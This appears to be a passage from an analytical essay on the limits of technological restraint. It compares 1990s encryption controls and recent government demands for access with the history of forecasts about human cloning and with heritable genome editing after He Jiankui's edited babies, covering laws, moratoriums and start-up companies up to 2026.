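The controls could not keep PGP from anyone determined to have it, because copying software costs almost nothing and nobody can recall a program once it is published. Nor can anyone recall an AI model's files once people have downloaded them. But copying did not bring encryption to the general public. The National Research Council committee thought that hundreds of thousands of people could probably have downloaded encryption software in 1996, yet few people used any. Most wanted it built into products they already had, from companies they trusted.

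Foreign suppliers mattered less than the controls' critics claimed. By March 1996, an American security company had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, many of them foreign. But a government study found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption, and the committee found serious faults in several of the specialised foreign products. One British program accepted single-character keys. Even so, the possibility that foreign companies would improve and take customers from American ones was still a strong argument in Congress.

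Commercial demand was probably the most important cause of mass use. Online shops needed to protect card numbers. American software companies made about half their sales abroad and did not want to maintain a weak version for foreign customers. By 1999 more than half the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the export controls. The timing suggests that the Bernstein ruling in May that year added to the pressure, but the courts had not settled the question when the government relaxed the controls.

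The government also chose not to try stronger measures. In 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have banned the domestic sale of encryption without government access, but Congress did not pass it. Programmers would have found ways around a ban, as the National Research Council committee warned, but large companies would mostly have obeyed it, and most people use what large companies sell. The 1990s are therefore good evidence that governments could not keep encryption from determined users, but much weaker evidence that they could not have kept it out of ordinary products.

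Baker's warning about criminals has proved less accurate than Hughes's forecast. In 2010, according to Blaze, American investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Blaze says this was because they could usually find the unencrypted message, or the key, on a computer at one end. Large messaging services did not yet encrypt everything by default, and by 2019 investigators were reporting hundreds of wiretaps a year that they could not decipher. The statistics also leave out wiretaps that police never requested because they expected to learn nothing. Still, encryption has not guaranteed criminals secrecy. In 2020 French police read the messages of thousands of users of EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, by installing spyware on the handsets.

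### Demands for access since 2022

Governments now concentrate on the companies that run encrypted services. A few companies store or carry most people's private data, which gives governments a point of control they did not have with PGP.

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, the home secretary can serve a company with a technical capability notice. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that the notice requires the company to be able to assist when a warrant arrives, and can order it to remove encryption it applied. The notice does not authorise surveillance of anyone, and a judicial commissioner must approve it.

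In late 2024 the Home Office served Apple with a legal order over Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups, photos and notes with keys that Apple does not hold. Apple would not build a way to access the encrypted data. In February 2025 it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain, so it keeps the keys to their backups and can hand over the data if the law requires it. iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted, so only the people communicating can read or hear what is sent.

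Britain dropped the first notice in 2025 after months of negotiation with the Trump administration, because it would have covered American customers as well. The Home Office then issued a second one that exempted them. Henrys reports in *Apple launches new legal challenge to UK attempt to access encrypted user* that Apple challenged the second notice in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal that hears such cases rejected the government's claim that confirming a notice exists would harm national security. TechRadar expects a final hearing in 2027 (*'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*).

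The British government has made strong encryption less available to Apple's customers, although it has not obtained the back door it asked for. Anyone in Britain can still encrypt files with other software before storing them online, but most people keep the settings their phone offers. The government has been more cautious about messages. The Online Safety Act of 2023 could require companies to scan them before encryption, but ministers said they would not enforce this because there was no secure way to do it, according to Reason's *Apple Takes U.K. to Court Over Demand To Weaken Encryption* (2025).

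The European Union has argued about similar scanning since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse online. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the proposal would have let authorities order services, including encrypted ones, to search users' messages for abuse images and signs of grooming. One method is client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a message before encrypting it. This leaves the encryption itself intact but exposes the message to someone besides the recipient.

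The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from such orders. In October 2025 Denmark, which was then chairing the member states' negotiations, proposed dropping mandatory scanning and making permanent a temporary rule that allows companies to scan voluntarily. In March 2026 Parliament refused by one vote to extend the temporary rule, which lapsed in April. In July the EU adopted a new interim version, which runs until April 2028.

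By late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the permanent law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), from the privacy community anoni.net. A document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which was chairing the talks, wanted to delete the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning, as the news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. More than 600 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter against the plans. Negotiators had scheduled a round of talks for 8 December, which they hoped would be the last.

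## Human reproductive cloning, 1997 to 2026

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. Within a year people were promising to clone a human being, and some were calling it inevitable. Almost thirty years later, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. Cloning a person requires human eggs, a skilled embryologist and women willing to carry the pregnancies, unlike encryption, which spread because anyone could copy a program.

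Reproductive cloning produces a whole animal or person with the same nuclear DNA as an existing one. Therapeutic cloning begins the same way but stops at an embryo a few days old, from which researchers take stem cells that can grow into any tissue. Scientists have done this with human cells, but the forecasts were about cloned babies.

### What Dolly showed

The method is called somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any cell of the body other than a sperm or an egg. The steps are:

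1. Take an unfertilised egg and remove its nucleus, which holds nearly all of its DNA.
2. Fuse the egg with a somatic cell from the animal to be copied.
3. Start the egg dividing with an electric pulse or a chemical, as a sperm normally would.
4. Put the resulting embryo into the womb of a surrogate mother.

The embryologist Hans Spemann proposed the technique in 1938, according to The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, and John Gurdon's work with frogs in 1962 later won him a Nobel Prize. In the early 1980s the cell biologist Davor Solter tried and failed to make mammalian cells revert to an embryonic state, and declared it impossible. Dolly proved him wrong, with DNA from the stored cells of a ewe that had been dead for several years.

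The Roslin team made 277 attempts. Only 29 of the fused eggs grew into embryos that the team could transfer to ewes, and one became a lamb, Dolly. Her birth proved that an egg can reset the nucleus of an adult mammal's cell, but not that it does so reliably or that the method would work in monkeys or people.

### The forecasts of 1997 to 2003

Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist who had worked on fertility research, made the first well-known promise to clone a human. In January 1998 he wanted to start within 90 days, according to *Excerpts from Palca’s Report*, from National Public Radio, and The Harvard Crimson reported that he expected to produce a clone within 18 months. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Announces Plans for the First Human Clone* reported that he meant to act before Congress could ban the procedure. "Cloning is inevitable," he wrote in *WIRED* that March. But the bioethicist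 Arthur Caplan gave him the same chance of success as "my Uncle Morty", and Time's *Cloning's Kevorkian* reported that Seed admitted he had no financing.

Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton University, made a fuller argument in his 1997 book *Remaking Eden*. He thought that some people would pay for cloning to have children of their own, and that private fertility clinics would supply it. A national ban would only move the clinics, he argued, because a government could not stop its citizens from travelling to one elsewhere.

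*WIRED* announced on its February 2001 cover that someone would clone a human in the next 12 months. The story inside, Alexander's *(You)2* (2001), called human cloning "inevitable" but said that nobody knew when it would happen. Alexander had met a molecular biologist, whom he called the Creator, and had spoken to a European businessman who wanted his dead son back. They planned to use a fertility clinic in an Asian country with no ban on cloning, and to put cloned embryos into five to ten surrogate mothers. Mark Sauer, a fertility doctor at Columbia University, estimated the cost at $50,000 to $60,000 and said that someone, somewhere, would do it. Kurzweil (2001) wrote in a column for the same magazine, *Human cloning is the least of it*, that he had "no doubt" it would happen soon.

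Experts in animal cloning, not only cranks, made these forecasts. Alan Trounson, an Australian who cloned animals and opposed cloning people, told Alexander that cloning a person "could be done tomorrow". Michael Bishop, president of the animal-cloning company Infigen, believed that somebody had already done it, and said that the colleagues he talked to at a closed meeting of animal cloners all agreed. Bishop had a stake in the subject because Infigen owned a patent on a crucial step. But he and his colleagues knew more about cloning cattle than almost anyone, and they wrongly assumed that cloning people would be about as easy.

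Two groups then set themselves deadlines or claimed success. In January 2001 Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, and Panos Zavos, an American fertility specialist, announced a private consortium. Kirby (2001) reported in the BBC's *Cloned human planned 'by 2003'* that one member hoped for a cloned baby within 12 to 24 months. The other group, Clonaid, belonged to the Raelians, a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity by cloning. Its director, the chemist Brigitte Boisselier, had told Discover in about 1998, for *A Clone of One's Own*, that she expected "a lot of cloned people" everywhere in the world within a few years.

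| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, January 1998 | He clones a human | Mid-1999 | Failed |
| Boisselier, about 1998 | Many cloned people worldwide | "A few years" | Failed |
| Kurzweil, January 2001 | Human cloning occurs | "Soon" | Failed |
| Antinori and Zavos, January 2001 | A cloned baby | January 2003 | Failed |
| *WIRED* cover, February 2001 | Someone clones a human | February 2002 | Failed |
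| Sauer, February 2001 | Someone, somewhere, does it | None | Still open |

Later in 2001, an American company, Advanced Cell Technology, reported a cloned human embryo of six cells. This probably doesn't bear out the *WIRED* cover, because Alexander knew of two earlier claims of this kind and did not count them. He wrote that there might have been a first human clone if someone had put either embryo into a surrogate mother.

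### Claims of success

Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl, Eve, in December 2002 and of a boy in January 2003. By 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. Comparing a child's DNA with the donor's would have shown whether the child was a clone, but Clonaid refused to allow independent tests. Antinori and Zavos each said they had started cloned pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. CNN's timeline *Cloning Fast Facts* (August 2026) lists no confirmed human clone.

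Nobody can rule out a secret success, since a healthy clone would look like any other child. But the people who tried hardest wanted fame or customers, and they would have needed proof to get either.

Three news stories from 2026 revived the subject without changing the result. In March *MIT Technology Review* reported that a start-up, R3 Bio, had pitched the idea of brainless human clones as replacement bodies. R3 Bio replied that it works with microscopic structures in cell culture, but Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) noted that the company never said whether the report was accurate. In July the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson wrote "I just cloned myself", but The Indian Express' *Bryan Johnson says he ‘cloned’ himself* explained that he had only had his blood cells turned into stem cells. In October Vaughn published a 2020 interview with Zavos in *The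 Father of Human Cloning Speaks Out* (2026).

### How hard it is to clone a primate

Forecasters who set deadlines before 2003 underestimated how difficult the biology was. Researchers could put a new nucleus into a human egg, but the egg divided only a few times. They could not keep the embryo alive for the five or six days needed to make stem cells from it. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk claimed to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos, but his results were fraudulent.

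Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group at Oregon Health & Science University succeeded in deriving stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, after years of monkey research that used more than 15,000 eggs. According to Greely (2020) in *Human reproductive cloning*, caffeine in the culture medium made the difference. Other laboratories soon repeated the result. Mitalipov wanted stem cells and did not try to start a pregnancy.

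A cloned embryo that yields stem cells may still be unable to develop into a baby. In 2001 the Oregon researcher Don Wolf expected to make monkeys pregnant with clones that spring, but the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method were not born until shortly before January 2018, when a team in Shanghai announced them. The team had used about 80 cloned embryos to get six pregnancies and two live births. Both survivors came from the cells of a fetus. The clones made from adult cells died within hours, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *The First Monkey Clones Produced by Method that Made Dolly*. This mattered for human cloning because most would-be customers wanted to copy an adult or a child. In 2019 Chinese researchers cloned five macaques, this time from a gene-edited monkey that had already been born.

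Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, then tried to clone rhesus monkeys, a related species. They transferred 484 cloned embryos into 96 surrogates. One infant was born alive, and it died within a day. The team found that the cloned embryos had lost some of the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active, and that the placentas were abnormal.

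Liao and colleagues therefore gave the clones a different placenta. They removed the inner cells, which become the body, from an embryo made by ordinary fertilisation and replaced them with the inner cells of a cloned embryo. The fertilised embryo's outer shell then supplied most of the placenta. Starting from 113 cloned embryos, they transferred 11 rebuilt embryos into seven surrogates and got one healthy male, who was still alive more than two years later. Doing this in humans would use up a second embryo for each attempt.

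In the two earlier macaque projects, 2.5% and 1.5% of the embryos transferred led to live births. Nobody knows whether humans would be similar, but if they were, each live birth would take roughly 40 to 67 transferred embryos. So cloning a child was probably impossible in 2001, and by 2019 it was possible but dangerous.

Low success rates don't always stop people. Alexander pointed out that in-vitro fertilisation (IVF) began with a success rate of about 5% per treatment, and that patients came anyway. He also noted that doctors tried it on women before they tried it on laboratory primates. But most failed IVF cycles end without a pregnancy, while cloning also causes miscarriages, stillbirths and sick newborns, and few doctors would want to be responsible for those.

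### Who wanted a clone

Some people did ask for cloning. Sauer said he got at least one request a week, and Wolf heard from infertile patients all over the world. Boisselier claimed to have nearly 200 customers ready to pay $200,000 each. Her figure deserves little trust, since she was selling the service and gave inconsistent accounts of where her laboratory was.

Many of the people Alexander interviewed had lost a child, and cloning could not give them what they wanted. A clone would be a younger twin of the dead child, grown in a different womb at a different time, with a little DNA from the egg that the child might not have shared. Greely doubts that the public understood this, and he notes that more rich people are seeking immortality than in 1997. Infertile couples had better options than cloning. By 2001 doctors could inject a single sperm into an egg, which let many men with very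 few sperm have children of their own.

Medical researchers also had less need for cloning. They had hoped to clone a patient's cells to make tissue that the patient's immune system would accept. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into stem cells without eggs or embryos, and in 2007 he and the American James Thomson separately did the same with human cells. This was much simpler than cloning, and it removed the main respectable reason to improve the cloning of human embryos. Discover later reported that only a handful of laboratories still worked on cloning. Johnson's supposed clone in 2026 came from Yamanaka's method.

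Weak demand plausibly explains why cloning never became common, but it doesn't explain why nobody has done it even once, since a single determined customer would have been enough to prove Seed right.

### Bans and the 2005 declaration

When Seed announced his plan, only Britain and Germany had laws that prevented human cloning, according to Times Higher Education. Within a week, President Bill Clinton, members of Congress and the French president, Jacques Chirac, had called for bans. Japan prohibited human cloning in 2000. In the United States, a federal bill stalled because scientists feared it would also stop stem cell research. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead claimed authority over any attempt and required an approval it knew no applicant could get. Some states made cloning a felony.

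Governments could not agree on a worldwide treaty. Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, but when France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban it in 2001, the United States and others insisted on banning therapeutic cloning as well. In March 2005 the United Nations General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life".

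In early 2001, Singapore, India, Russia and Brazil were among the countries without a ban, and Greely wrote in 2020 that many countries still had none. The Creator had chosen a clinic in one of these countries to get around the bans. The FDA stopped Clonaid's work at a laboratory in West Virginia, but Clonaid said it had moved to the Bahamas. Silver was right that a ban in one country could send a cloner to another, but he wrongly expected the cloner to find a competent clinic there.

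The laws also don't easily explain why people stopped announcing plans to clone humans. Most of the bans came before the boldest promises, and Greely found that the law had hardly changed in the twenty years before he wrote. He called the lack of announcements after 2013 a real mystery, because the promises had stopped just as cloning a human was becoming feasible.

### Careers

Karpf thinks the forecasters misunderstood how scientists work. He mainly criticizes a short story in the March 1998 *WIRED*, in which biologists at the University of Pennsylvania secretly clone a girl. He argues that a real team would have had to lie to the university's ethics board and falsify its annual reports, and that everyone would have been fired, with or without tenure, and the junior researchers would never have found another post. He doubts that a whole team would run that risk for an experiment that had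 taken 277 attempts in sheep. He adds that basic research is expensive and that private investors rarely pay for it.

Alexander's reporting supports Karpf on this, although Alexander himself drew the opposite conclusion. The Creator would not let Alexander print his name because his university would have fired him at once. Fertility doctors told Alexander that public disapproval, more than the FDA, kept them from trying openly. Jamie Grifo of New York University had moved nuclei between women's eggs to treat infertility, which was not cloning, but he gave up the work after a call from a senior federal health official made his university uneasy. Fear of punishment was not the only restraint. Two scientists who cloned cattle at Infigen said they could not bring themselves to do it with human cells.

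Career penalties work best against people with careers to lose. Antinori and Zavos ran private practices and sought publicity, and Boisselier said she had already lost her job over cloning. None of them has proved that a cloning attempt succeeded, probably because they lacked the skill or the help of the few people who had it. Lack of expertise was the main obstacle to human cloning, and most of the experts worked in institutions that would have punished them for attempting it. The threat of punishment is a strong restraint, but it did not stop He Jiankui, a university scientist in China, from producing gene-edited babies in 2018.

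### The same method in animals

Cloning spread quickly where people wanted clones and the law allowed them. CNN's timeline includes a kitten in 2002, a horse in 2003 and a dog in 2005. By 2011, seven clones of one drug-detection dog were working at Incheon airport in South Korea. Several companies now clone pets and livestock, and a champion polo team has played on cloned ponies. *What's horned, fluffy, and ethically dubious?* (Yeung, 2026) reports that scientists are cloning yaks in Tibet. Even Hwang found a second career in the field. He co-wrote *Impact of co-transfer of embryos produced by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Son, Jeong and colleagues, 2022), which describes cloning Tibetan mastiffs and toy poodles.

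The norm against human cloning may not explain the whole difference between dogs and people, because animal cloning differs from human cloning in other ways. Animal breeders can discard failures. *Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer* reports on 18,649 cloned embryos that led to 318 piglets, of which 75 were stillborn, another 100 died soon after birth, and 97 were healthy. The genetic engineering may have caused some of the losses, but no fertility clinic could operate with results even remotely like these. Some animals are also easier to clone than primates. Liao and colleagues give live birth rates of 5% to 20% for cattle, against 1% to 3% for most mammals. Horse breeders also have a reason to clone a champion, because its genes are valuable, while most people who want a child don't need a copy of anyone.

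Monkeys are a fairer comparison because they are biologically close to humans and Chinese scientists could clone them legally with public money. Still, the Shanghai team's announcement came 21 years after Dolly's, and the three projects together produced eight surviving animals. So the norm was not what kept people from cloning a child in 2001, though it has probably mattered much more since about 2019. If human cloning had been as acceptable as IVF, some clinic would likely have tried the macaque method by now, and a few cloned children might exist.

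The norm against cloning humans and the difficulty of doing it also reinforce each other. Researchers improved animal cloning by transferring hundreds of embryos and studying the failures, which nobody can openly do with women. The danger to the child is also one of the best arguments for the norm. In about 2000, the ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine left the moral question open but advised doctors against cloning on safety grounds. A method that reliably produced healthy monkeys would weaken that argument and put more pressure on the norm than Seed or Clonaid did.

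## Heritable genome editing, 2015 to 2026

Editing the genes of a human embryo turned out to be much easier than cloning a person. In December 2015 scientists from several countries met in Washington to discuss whether anyone should make a baby from an edited embryo. Less than three years later, a researcher in China announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. A third child from his experiment was born in 2019, and by December 2026 nobody had shown that any other children had been born from edited embryos.

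### Body cells and embryos

Genome editing means changing a cell's DNA at a chosen place. Doctors can edit a patient's somatic cells, such as blood cells in sickle-cell disease, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Eggs, sperm and early embryos belong to the germline. A change made there can reach every cell of the resulting child, including the child's own eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations. The editing becomes heritable only when someone uses the embryo to start a pregnancy. Some countries let researchers edit embryos in a dish but not transfer them to a womb.

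CRISPR-Cas9, which Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues described in 2012, made edited babies seem near. A short piece of RNA guides a protein, Cas9, to a matching stretch of DNA, and the protein cuts both strands of the DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it often adds or loses a few letters, which can disable a gene. If researchers supply a template, the cell sometimes copies it into the gap. Older tools required a new engineered protein for each target, but CRISPR needs only a new piece of RNA, which any laboratory can order. Fertility clinics already inject sperm into eggs, and they could inject the editing ingredients in much the same way.

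Embryos are still harder to edit safely than blood. A laboratory can edit millions of blood cells outside the body and test a sample before returning them to the patient. An embryo has only a few cells, and testing a cell means removing it. If the editor is still active after the embryo first divides, cells can end up with different changes. Because of this variation, called mosaicism, the tested cells may not match the rest.

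In April 2015 Chinese researchers reported the first attempt to edit human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. They successfully modified only four of the 86 embryos, and most of those had unintended changes, according to Antarctica Journal's *Gene editing*.

### What people expected in 2015

Doudna responded to the Chinese experiment by warning that most of the public "does not appreciate what is coming". She named no event or date, so nobody can judge whether she was right. The geneticist Craig Venter went much further that year in the journal *Nature Biotechnology*, where he called human germline engineering inevitable and said he thought there would be basically no effective way to regulate it. These two predictions have not proved equally accurate.

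In *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), the organisers of the Washington summit supported laboratory research but called any clinical use of germline editing irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Regulators would also have to oversee it. No proposed use met these criteria in 2015. The organisers made no forecast, but they wanted the question revisited regularly as science and public opinion changed.

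The committee did not say how to measure a societal consensus, or whether one country's agreement would be enough. In February 2017 the American academies published a longer list of conditions for future trials, including the absence of reasonable alternatives. Some critics thought the list made trials sound closer than the 2015 statement had.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He wanted to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter immune cells. People who inherit a 32-letter deletion in this gene from both parents are highly resistant to those strains.

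He's team washed the sperm to remove HIV before fertilisation, as fertility clinics can do, so the children did not need gene editing to be born without the virus. The editing might have protected them against infection later in life, but people can avoid that by other means. The experiment would therefore have failed the 2017 test that there be no reasonable alternative, however well the editing had worked.

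The editing did not work well. According to the data He presented, neither twin has the natural 32-letter deletion:

- *Nana* has changes in both copies of the gene. One copy lost four letters and the other gained one. Both changes probably disable the protein, but nobody had studied them in people.
- *Lulu* has one normal copy and one that lacks 15 letters. The altered copy may still make a working protein, and the normal one certainly should, so she is probably not resistant.

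He Jiankui knew from tests of a few cells that one embryo had an unedited copy of the target gene. He transferred it anyway and said the parents had agreed. His data also contained signs of mosaicism. No independent laboratory has published an examination of the children, so nobody outside his circle can say with confidence whether the editing changed other parts of their DNA.

Even so, the evidence that these children exist is much better than any Clonaid offered for the clones it claimed to have produced. In January 2019, investigators in Guangdong province confirmed the twins' birth and a second pregnancy, and a court later established that there were three babies. Little is publicly known about the third, whom He Jiankui has called Amy.

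He Jiankui's small team had made edited babies with modest resources, using a method that many laboratories already knew. By his own account, the twin pregnancy took 11 embryos and six attempts. Cloning one baby would take at least 40 embryos if humans resembled the macaques in the Chinese cloning projects.

### The people who knew

He Jiankui worked in secret, but several foreign scientists knew of his plans or of the pregnancy. Matthew Porteus of Stanford University told him the idea was reckless and urged him to talk to senior people in China. Stephen Quake, also at Stanford, had once supervised He and advised him to obtain ethical approval. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 and replied that he disapproved and did not want to hear more. Michael Deem, He's doctoral adviser at Rice University, told the Associated Press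 he had been present when volunteers gave consent. Deem's lawyers later said he had done no human research.

None of the people who knew of He Jiankui's plans warned the public. They had no obvious international body to tell, and He assured people that he had the approvals he needed. Stanford reviewed the conduct of its own staff and cleared them. In 2021 advisers to the World Health Organization recommended a channel for reporting work like He's.

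Karpf argued that a whole team would not risk its careers on a forbidden cloning experiment. He Jiankui's team took that risk with genome editing, and he used forged papers to get around the ethics board. Colleagues' private disapproval did not stop him either. The norm had much more force after he announced the experiment, when nearly everyone in the field condemned him and his university dismissed him.

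On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. It also sentenced two colleagues, Zhang Renli to two years and Qin Jinzhou to a suspended term of 18 months. Prosecutors had to use a general medical offence because China's 2003 rules for fertility clinics banned genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction but did not make it a specific crime.

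China then changed its laws. Its new civil code, in force since January 2021, requires work on human genes and embryos to obey the law and respect ethics. An amendment to the criminal code, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in the worst. In 2024 the science ministry issued guidelines that for now rule out clinical research on germline editing.

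### One forecast that came true and one that has not

The forecast that someone would make an edited baby came true within three years of the summit. Venter had set no deadline, so a birth in 2040 would also have proved him right.

The forecast that others would soon follow failed, though there was some reason to expect it. In December 2018, days after He Jiankui's announcement, a fertility clinic in Dubai wrote to ask whether he could teach its staff to edit embryos. In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov told *Nature* that he hoped to transfer edited embryos to women, possibly before the end of that year, if he could get approval. Rebrikov first proposed to edit CCR5 and later a gene that causes deafness. That October, Russia's health ministry called such work premature, and Rebrikov has not announced a pregnancy.

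Rebrikov's case is useful because he openly wanted to go ahead and had access to a fertility clinic. He asked for permission and did not get it, and a ministry statement seems to have been enough to stop him. Someone else could still ignore a government's refusal.

*The implications of designer babies*, a 2026 blog post from the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, described He's experiment as the only case so far. A later birth could have been kept secret, since He hid his own work until the twins were born. Someone hiding a medical success would have less reason to seek publicity than Clonaid did. But after eight years without a documented successor, forecasts of rapid spread have clearly failed. Forecasts that more births will happen eventually could still prove correct.

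### What the law forbids

In the most complete legal survey, from 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues examined the policies of 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. Of these, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions. The other 21 had no clear prohibition, but none explicitly permitted it. The survey counted guidelines as well as laws, so some of the prohibitions carried no penalty, as in China before 2021.

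The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, which Hildt (2016) cites in *Human Germline Interventions*, binds the roughly thirty states that have ratified it. Article 13 allows changes to the genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of descendants. Britain and Germany have not ratified the convention but have their own bans. In the United States, Congress has since late 2015 used a clause in the annual budget to stop the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The ban lapses if Congress fails to renew the clause.

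In May 2024, South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council published guidelines with a section on heritable genome editing. Baylis and Hasson (2024) wrote in *South Africa amended its research guidelines* that the wording appeared to make the country the first to explicitly permit the creation of genome-edited children. That November, the council replied that heritable editing was still illegal because the ban on reproductive cloning "imports a prohibition" on it (Daily Maverick, 2024).

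Supporters of the guidelines disagreed with the council about the law, arguing in an allAfrica article that December that South African law already allowed genome editing and that the guidelines only added oversight. The dispute concerns section 57 of the National Health Act, which forbids manipulating genetic material for the purpose of reproductive cloning. Read narrowly, the ban does not cover editing. But the act defines reproductive cloning as manipulating genetic material to achieve the reproduction of a human being, which is broad enough that it could cover an edited embryo. No court has settled the question. By August 2025 the council had withdrawn the guidelines' section on genome editing and replaced it with a note promising more consultation.

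Japan's rules already forbade the reproductive use of edited embryos but set no penalty for transferring one. On 17 July 2026 Japan adopted a law with criminal penalties, which take effect on 24 July 2027, according to the Ukrainian news site UA.News. Basic research remains legal under supervision by government ministers. Tsutomu Sawai of Hiroshima University welcomed the law but warned that people might seek the procedure in countries with weaker rules. He also thought new safety evidence or changed ethical views could justify revising the ban.

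### Moratoriums and companies

After He's experiment, scientists disagreed about how firmly to rule out another. The organisers of the 2018 summit in Hong Kong thought the risks too great for trials, but said it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials". *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* contrasts this with an article in *Nature* a few months later, in which Charpentier, Eric Lander, Feng Zhang and others called for a moratorium. They proposed that countries allow no clinical uses for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then decide for themselves under agreed conditions. Governments never adopted the moratorium as a treaty. In 2023, a third summit, in London, concluded that heritable editing remained unacceptable at that time.

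On 27 May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable genome editing, though they cannot enforce one on anyone else. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) describes heritable editing as far too risky and ethically fraught for clinical use. The three groups represent scientists and companies that treat patients' somatic cells. A scandal over edited babies could damage their field, so they have a reason to be cautious but also a commercial interest in keeping somatic and heritable editing separate.

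Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, three American companies interested in editing embryos, became known that year. In November 2025 the three societies repeated their call. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejected the claim that work should proceed because "the technology is ready", since nobody had shown that heritable editing could be done without adverse effects.

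Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised almost $30 million. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, his husband Oliver Mulherin, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article based on British and American reports, says the company was considering the United Arab Emirates for its early research. The Emirates was one of the five countries in the 2020 survey whose prohibition had possible exceptions. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company has no current plans to start a pregnancy and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering a trial.

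Bootstrap Bio closed at the end of 2025 because it could not raise more money. Its founder, Chase Denecke, said few investors understood the technology or how it could become a business, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix, which was relaying an October 2026 report in the Financial Times. Denecke had expected the first customers to be parents who would travel to countries with lax rules on IVF.

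Manhattan Genomics broke up after its founders, Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli, quarrelled over where it should operate. Tie says it returned its remaining capital to investors. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* dates the closure to March 2026, based on a post by Tie, while Phoenix puts it some months earlier. Neither Manhattan nor Bootstrap published a scientific breakthrough.

In March 2026 Tie started Origin Genomics in New York. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes the company's work as very early. Its scientists take stem cells from donated embryos that carry disease mutations and test whether their editing tools can correct the mutations. Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to let the FDA consider trials, and says she has no interest in enhancing traits.

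A fourth company, Nucleus Genomics, already has customers for its embryo screening, which costs $9,999 and covers more than 30 diseases and traits, including eye colour and IQ. More than 165 clinics offer the service. Nucleus is also funding research on germline editing at Columbia University and hopes to sell editing eventually. If embryo editing becomes legal anywhere, Nucleus will have a way to reach parents, which Preventive and Origin lack.

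### How much the rule against edited babies explains

The absence of successors to He Jiankui is better evidence of restraint than the absence of human clones, because for most of the period since Dolly nobody had the skill to clone a person. He Jiankui's method needed no scarce material and worked well enough to produce three live children, and thousands of fertility clinics could have hired someone to repeat it. Yet Rebrikov stopped when his government objected, South Africa withdrew its guidelines, and China and Japan strengthened their bans. Even the new companies promise to do research first. Will Harborne of the investment firm LongGame Ventures told the Financial Times that his firm was unwilling to invest in embryo editing soon because of ethical problems.

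Other causes also contributed to this restraint. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, explains that CRISPR-Cas9 can cause large unintended changes in embryos, possibly even the loss of a whole chromosome. A doctor might decide against editing embryos for that reason alone, whatever colleagues would think.

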